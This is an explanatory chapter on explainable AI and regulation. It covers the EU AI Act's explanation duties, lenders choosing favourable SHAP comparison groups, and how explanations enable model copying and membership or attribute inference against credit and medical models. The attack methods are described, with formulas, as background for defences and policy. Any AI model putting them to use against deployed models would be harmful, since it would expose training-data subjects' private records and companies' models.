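The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, adds duties for *high-risk* systems, including AI for credit assessment, employment and education. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses it. A software company that sells a credit model to a bank is the provider, and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

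Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The article gives a refused borrower nothing, and it gives doctors little directly, as Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*. They studied software that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care, so that coordinators can decide whom to move when beds run out. If the software counts as high-risk, its provider must give the hospital a system it can interpret, and the hospital must put trained people in charge of overseeing it and tell patients when it plays a part in decisions about them. But the Act has no technical requirements based on what clinicians, the readers whom BLUE and RED handle worst, need from an explanation.

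Article 86 requires the deployer to give an affected person, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (activeMind.legal, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

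Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it covers decisions a deployer takes "on the basis of" an AI system's output, so a bank can't avoid it by having a loan officer sign the refusal. It also directs requests for an explanation to the deployer. CK sought her explanation from the company that calculated the score, but under Article 86 someone like her would ask the phone operator, which may not know how the score was calculated. The operator would need the information that a provider has to supply under Article 13.

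### When the duties apply

Articles 13 and 86 were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed Article 13 and the other main requirements for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They did this through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. For AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

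The legislators did not postpone Article 86, which belongs to a later chapter on remedies. On paper, people have therefore had this right since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. The new regulation doesn't settle whether the right applies in the meantime. A bank could argue that none of its systems will legally be high-risk until December 2027. A borrower could reply that the annex already names credit assessment, and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay the right.

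The Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption refers to the whole Act, so a private lender might also rely on it against a claim under Article 86. This gives lenders a reason to keep old models. For now, a borrower whose application was refused automatically has a firmer claim under the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in place.

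### Documents and tests for the authorities

Other duties serve readers who look for faults. Article 11 requires providers to write technical documentation that lets national authorities and *notified bodies* (accredited outside assessors) judge whether a system complies. The amended text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The table compares these duties for a credit model.

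| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Colour | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The company that processes the data | The affected person | BLUE | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | The affected person | BLUE | August 2026 on paper, but disputable |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider | The deployer | Mixed | December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 11 | The provider | Authorities and notified bodies | Closer to RED | December 2027 |

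The documentation resembles a RED explanation because its reader is an expert and it can be long and technical. But the provider writes it to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements, not to find what is wrong with the model, as a developer does when debugging. For most of the listed uses, including credit, the provider itself also carries out the assessment before release. Among these uses, only biometric systems currently involve a notified body.

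Tests by outsiders are closer to RED XAI. The regulation of July 2026 gives the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act, the power to order access to a system and explanations of it, to question staff, and to appoint independent experts and auditors. A company that gives it misleading information risks a fine. These powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. An ordinary lender will deal with a national authority instead. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that handle discrimination cases, can get a system's documentation through that authority.

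### Who benefits from the truth

A developer debugging her model wants the true reason it fails, and so does everyone helping her. A bank that refuses someone a loan may prefer to give her an explanation she can't use against it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first setting cooperative and the second adversarial. They also count scientific research as cooperative and, to a degree, medical diagnosis, since a company that sells a skin cancer detector wants doctors to use it well. Their other adversarial examples are job applications, university admissions and bail.

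Someone who keeps giving the same colleagues bad reasons will lose their trust, so she has a motive to be truthful. That motive is weaker for a bank explaining a decision to an applicant, because the bank may never hear from the applicant again and the applicant usually can't test the explanation.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so a provider can give an adversarial explanation without lying, by choosing among several defensible ones. The choice of comparison group illustrates this. Suppose the invented lender's model adds up separate contributions from income, debt and postcode, and the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.40. One applicant has a risk of 0.50, including 0.15 from her postcode. Most other postcodes add nothing. In an additive model like this one, a feature's SHAP score is its contribution for her minus its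 average contribution in the comparison group.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with applicants from her postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk in the group | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Income | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Debt | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| Postcode | +0.14 | 0 |
| Her risk | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both columns are correct. Her postcode is the main reason for the refusal in the first column. In the second, debt ranks first and her postcode scores zero because everyone in the group shares it. A lender that fears being accused of ethnic discrimination would prefer the second column, and could defend it as a fair comparison with her neighbours.

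Counterfactuals leave the lender the same freedom. The applicant would have got the loan if she had had a smaller debt that lowered her risk by 0.10, or if she had lived at most other addresses. The lender can mention the debt and leave out the address. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, it would at least have to tell her that it used her postcode, but it might do so in a list of all the data it considered. She would then not learn that a different address alone could have got her the loan. It is unclear whether a court would accept such an explanation.

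### How much choice a provider has

Bordt and colleagues tested this freedom on public datasets. They applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction of whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. SHAP gave a large score to the person's age, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked capital gains first. For German credit records with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.

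A provider can also influence the explanations by its choice of model. On records of diabetes patients, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP scores could differ even in those cases. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one model also worked for another that was about equally accurate. An examiner would find it hard to object to either model.

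In the most worrying example, the SHAP scores of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random labels. Someone who saw only the scores could not have told whether the model had learned anything about cancer.

These experiments show that providers can choose between explanations, but not that banks exploit this, because Bordt and colleagues didn't examine any real refusal letters. The Dun & Bradstreet case is some evidence that the worry is realistic, since the explanation apparently contradicted the assessment. However, that would be a cruder failing than carefully choosing between two correct explanations, and the judgment doesn't establish whether it was deliberate.

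Their conclusion that such explanations are "either trivial or harmful" also goes too far. A bank loses money when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it shares some of the applicant's interests. If it tells her the reason was an unpaid bill, and she has a receipt showing she paid it, both benefit. The conflict is sharpest when an honest explanation would expose the bank to a lawsuit or a fine.

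### The colours and the conflict

Conflicts of interest have to be considered separately from whether an explanation is RED or BLUE. Despite the colour's connotations, RED explanations are often used by people whose interests align. For example, a developer who attacks her own model has the same interests as everyone else involved. BLUE explanations are often given where interests conflict, and a borrower who receives a simple, friendly letter may be dealing with a lender whose interests are opposed to his.

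| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
|---|---|---|
| RED | A developer debugs her own model | A regulator investigates a bank's model |
| BLUE | A doctor uses a diagnosis model | A borrower contests a refusal |

Researchers usually test an explanation method by running it honestly, with sensible settings, and checking whether the result is faithful or useful. This is reasonable for debugging, because the developer will also choose the settings honestly. For a contested loan, researchers should also test what happens when the provider picks the settings that suit it best, as it might in practice. A method that works well for the developer may fail this second test, even if the borrower would find its explanation clear.

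### Outside examiners and direct tests

An independent examiner could check the bank's letter on the borrower's behalf. To test whether the bank's explanations reflect how it makes decisions, the examiner must be able to submit invented applications and see the results. But Bordt and colleagues point out that someone with this access no longer needs the bank's explanations. She can resubmit the refused application with a different postcode. In the example, this lowers the risk from 0.50 to 0.35 and the model approves the loan, whichever column the bank printed in its letter. With a large set of applications, she can also compare how often the model approves people from different ethnic groups.

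Direct tests have limits too. The examiner has to think of the right change to try, and a model can use a less obvious stand-in for ethnicity than a postcode. Liu and Yang got encouraging results when they audited stroke models, but they had told their language model which kinds of flaw to look for. Explanation methods can suggest what to test next. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. They therefore object to explanations that the bank supplies, but their position still allows an examiner to use RED XAI.

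An examiner with the source code and training data can do more, such as retrain the model or detect deliberate manipulation of the explanations. But if several comparison groups are reasonable, she still can't prove that the bank chose the wrong one. Bordt and colleagues add that examining a system built by a large team would take a great deal of time and staff, and might be impossible in practice.

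A regulator could reduce the bank's freedom by prescribing the explanation method and the comparison group in advance. The rule would be somewhat arbitrary, but the bank could no longer choose the most convenient explanation after a complaint. It could still choose among equally accurate models, but only before it knew who would complain.

A test across thousands of applications may reveal discrimination, but it won't show a borrower that the bank recorded her income wrongly. She still needs a letter explaining the decision on her own application, and someone else needs the power to check that explanation.

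### Simpler models

The remaining option is to forbid black boxes for such decisions and require models that people can read, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes uses. Bordt and colleagues think this is the only solution if the provider is to have no discretion. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting.

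The invented lender's model only adds three numbers, but that simplicity alone doesn't protect the applicant, because the lender could still keep the postcode out of the explanation. She would be protected if she could see the scorecard itself, with 0.15 next to her postcode. A lender may well object that its scorecard is a trade secret. In a GDPR dispute over an automated refusal, it would then have to show the scorecard to the authority or a court, which would decide how much of it the applicant may see.

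## What explanations reveal to an adversary

When a lender sends a borrower a letter explaining why it refused her, a competitor can use the same letter to learn something about the lender's model. With enough explanations, someone might copy the model, find out whose records the lender trained it on, or work out what to write on the next application form to get approved. This isn't RED XAI, although the methods overlap, because a developer who attacks her own model wants to repair it. Someone who copies a lender's model keeps what he learns, and the lender may never hear about it.

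### Copying a linear model

Suppose a model multiplies each of *d* features by a weight and adds a constant:

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

Anyone who can choose a linear model's inputs and read its exact outputs can recover the model. An input of all zeros returns the constant *b*. An input with a 1 for the first feature and zeros elsewhere returns *w*₁ + *b*, and subtracting *b* gives the first weight. Repeating this for the other features recovers all *d* weights and the constant in *d* + 1 queries. Any *d* + 1 inputs that give independent equations would also work, but the zeros make the arithmetic easier.

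Gradient explanations make a linear model much faster to copy. The gradient with respect to a feature is that feature's weight, whatever the input, so one explanation contains all the weights. If the service also returns the output for that input, the copyist can work out *b* by subtraction. He then needs one request instead of 21 to copy a model with 20 features.

SHAP scores reveal nearly as much. In a linear model, the interventional score of a feature is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average in the comparison group. The copyist may not know the average, but it cancels out when he subtracts one applicant's score from another's. If two applicants' incomes differ by $10,000 and the richer one's income score is 0.05 lower, each extra $1,000 lowers the risk by 0.005. He can therefore work out all the weights from two explained applications that differ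 in every feature.

These calculations assume that an attacker can submit made-up inputs and get exact numbers back. A lender usually tells applicants only yes or no, and expects a real person behind each form. The danger is greater for a company that sells predictions over the internet, because a customer can send thousands of automated requests.

### Larger models

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended the argument to neural networks with one hidden layer of *h* units. For any input, each unit is either on or off, and the network behaves like a linear model until a unit switches. The gradient then changes by exactly that unit's weights, apart from their sign. The algorithm looks for all *h* changes by binary search along a random line, then uses more queries to determine the signs.

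The number of queries needed grows in proportion to *h* log *h*, where *h* is the number of hidden units, and does not depend on *d*, the number of input features. With outputs alone, it would grow at least in proportion to *h* times *d*. The proof requires the hidden units' weights to be linearly independent, so it does not apply to networks with more hidden units than features.

For deeper networks, the researchers trained copies to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. A copy of a small network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by only about a factor of ten. Averaging the gradients over noisy versions of the input, as the SmoothGrad method does, gave practically no protection.

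The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of gradients, because a gradient for a digit image contains at least 784 numbers, one per pixel, while a prediction contains ten. The explanation service in the experiments was also hypothetical. The results are still a good reason not to offer raw gradients to the public, who have little use for them.

### Counterfactuals and rankings

Borrowers can use counterfactuals, which show where the decision changes. For a linear model that answers only yes or no, the direction from an input to the nearest point on the decision boundary is the direction of the weights. A single counterfactual at exactly that point therefore reveals the entire decision rule, though not the scores. A counterfactual that changes only income is easier for a borrower to act on and reveals just one point on the boundary, so someone copying the model needs *d* suitable points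 to recover the rule.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that optimal counterfactuals also let an attacker efficiently copy decision trees and collections of trees. However, the attack requires the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses, which real services rarely offer.

A copyist can also train a new model on the answers and counterfactuals collected from the original. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, describes a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time on census data after 1,000 queries. Copying became easier still when the service returned several different counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommended doing for borrowers.

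Feature rankings seem to reveal much less. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier attack, AUTOLYCUS, which uses SHAP or LIME to decide which features to change in the next query. They replaced the ranking with a random choice and left the rest of the attack unchanged. Across six datasets and five kinds of model, the ranking gave no systematic advantage.

LIME did help in another way, by revealing the edges of the ranges into which it sorts each continuous feature. Knowing these edges improved a copy's agreement with the original by up to 41 percentage points. But by default the edges are quartiles of background data, so a copyist with similar data can calculate nearly the same ones. Magara and colleagues then built an attack that uses no explanations. On models with continuous features, its copies agreed with the original 7 percentage points more often than those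 AUTOLYCUS made with the edges.

This doesn't make SHAP scores safe to publish, because the attack used them only to rank features. A copyist who uses their exact sizes can calculate the weights of a linear model. Magara and colleagues also assumed that the copyist sees the model's probabilities, knows what type of model it is and has similar data. Under those conditions, a company gains little by withholding LIME's edges, because the copyist can reproduce them from his own data.

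### Who was in the training data

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, finding that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested whether explanations make it easier for an attacker to tell which records a model was trained on. The attacker had a set of records, half of them from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker requested an explanation for each record and measured how much its scores varied across features. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, and gradients are usually smaller far from the boundary. Low variation therefore suggests that the record was in the training data.

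Gradients leaked membership on two of the six datasets, shopping histories and Texas hospital stays. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation leaked somewhat less. The attack failed on the other four datasets. Memorisation accounts for part of the difference. The Texas model correctly classified 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones, whereas a model for census data scored 85% on both, and every attack on it failed. An attacker who already knew the size of the model's error on each record learned nothing more from the explanations.

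The clearest leak came from explanations that show the training records with the most influence on a prediction. An attacker only has to query the model with a record and check whether the explanation includes it, which would mean the record was in the training data. The table gives the share of training records that appeared in the explanations of their own predictions.

| Training data | One record shown | Five shown | Ten shown |
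|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Diabetic hospital patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Census records | 10% | 21% | 28% |

Children under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital data, and explanations that showed five records each exposed all of them. Some other minorities were also easier to find than average, though Black people in the census data were slightly harder. The training sets had only about 2,000 records, and the exposed share falls slowly as a dataset grows. A developer may need to see influential records to find a wrong label, but a hospital could hardly show them to another patient.

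### Later attacks and defences

LIME and SmoothGrad did no better than guessing in Shokri and colleagues' tests. For LIME this was weak reassurance, because they tested it only on models trained on 1,000 records, and in that setting even the gradient attack failed on the shopping data. Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026), in *XposedMIA*, have since found a way to use LIME. They take the small linear model that LIME fits around a record and calculate how far the record is from that model's decision boundary:

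$$\text{distance}=\frac{|e\cdot x+c-0.5|}{\lVert e\rVert}$$

Here *x* is the record, *e* holds LIME's coefficients and *c* is its constant. The attacker first needs about 30 records whose membership he already knows, because training records are farther from the boundary than other records in some models and closer to it in others. After that, one request per person is enough. The best success rate was 0.95. Few strangers have 30 confirmed records, but a hospital that helped to train a shared model would.

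*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) had already shown that the distance to a counterfactual can also reveal whether a record was in the training data. The attack's strength varies greatly. According to Oksuz and colleagues, in one test on credit data it identified 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In several tests on census and diabetes data, it performed about as well as guessing.

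An attacker may not even need access to the model. In *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals*, Babaei, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected counterfactuals meant for many users and checked, among other things, whether a target's record was unusually close to them. Some methods make this easier because they reuse training data to keep counterfactuals realistic. One copies values from a real training record, and another returns a training record unchanged, so the successful applicant shown to the borrower may be an actual customer.

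Developers can reduce the leak by altering the scores before they release them. In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on image models for leaks. They then adjusted each method's settings or, where a method had none, capped extreme scores, deleted weak ones and added noise. This reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and usefulness by at most 3.3% on average.

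Both figures call for some caution. Ben Hmida and colleagues measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, but a stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. Their attacker was also unusually well equipped, with access to part of the real training data. The attacker practised on non-training records from a different source, which may have made them easier to recognise. When training and non-training records came from the same source, the attack found at most 0.52% of the training records at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

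*Differential privacy* guarantees a limit on what a model reveals about any single record, rather than offering a measured reduction in leakage. The developer adds noise during training so that no one record can change the model much, and any explanation computed only from that model has the same protection. Oksuz and colleagues report that practical versions can make both predictions and explanations substantially worse. Differentially private training also doesn't prevent an adversary from copying the model.

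An explanation can also expose private information about the person whose application it describes. Someone who knows a linear model's weights and input averages can calculate a borrower's income from her SHAP scores, even if her record was never in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack of this kind that approximately recovered customers' data from services run by Google, Microsoft and IBM. A lender should therefore guard a detailed explanation as carefully as the application.

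### Improvement and false declaration

Applicants can also use explanations to get a better decision, which is often what the explanations are for. Biecek and Samek mention insurance customers who misstate their mileage, the number of drivers or their days abroad because they expect a lower premium. Biecek and Samek give no figures for how often this happens.

Suppose an insurer tells a customer who drives 15,000 miles a year that she would pay $200 less at 10,000. She could take the train to work, and both her premium and her risk of an accident would fall. She could also keep driving as much and write 10,000 on the form, and the insurer would charge too little for the risk. No explanation method can distinguish the two cases, because the model receives the same number in both, but an odometer reading would.

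Some honest changes improve a person's score without improving the outcome the score is meant to predict. A loan applicant who learns that a second bank account would help her can open one without becoming any more likely to repay. If many applicants do the same, the feature stops predicting repayment and the model gets worse.

Keeping the reasons secret is a poor remedy for either problem. The honest driver wouldn't learn how much she could save, and a dishonest one can still guess that lower mileage is cheaper. The insurer would do better to check what customers declare and base its prices on things that really affect the risk. Secrecy makes more sense for a filter against hate speech, another of Biecek and Samek's examples, because people who want to post abuse test such filters for gaps and the operator has no independent record, like an odometer reading, to check their posts against.

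### Less detail, fewer queries or vetted readers

A company that wants to limit misuse can put less into each explanation, for example by rounding the scores or offering one counterfactual instead of four. But a single counterfactual may suggest a change the borrower can't make, and outside researchers lose the exact scores they would need to compare regions or groups. The protection may also be slight. In one copying attack that Oksuz and colleagues review, a small distortion of the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

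Limits on queries restrict researchers far more than borrowers, who each need only a few explanations. Someone who tests for discrimination has to submit thousands of invented applications, which may look to the company just like an attempt to copy the model. A determined attacker can get around the limits by spreading queries over many accounts, but a university that follows the rules can't. Limits also do nothing against an attacker who collects explanations that other people have received.

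The third option is to give the public simple explanations and reserve gradients, influential training records and access to the model's internals for vetted auditors. Borrowers lose little they could have used, but they must rely on an auditor they didn't choose. Researchers and journalists without accreditation lose the most. ProPublica's reporters might never have got permission to examine COMPAS, especially if its maker had done the vetting. An auditor can also leak what she sees. Oksuz and colleagues classify access control as a proposal that nobody has yet tested against these attacks.

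Vetted access is still the best of the three for detailed explanations, provided that a regulator or another independent body decides who qualifies and includes outside researchers. Auditors should be able to query the model as well as read its explanations, because people can manipulate explanations, as Baniecki and Biecek (2023) document in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*.

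Restrictions on explanations are hardest to justify when the model is simple and its exact scores are already available. A competitor can copy a linear model with 20 features from 21 scores, so withholding explanations mainly hurts people who want to understand a decision.
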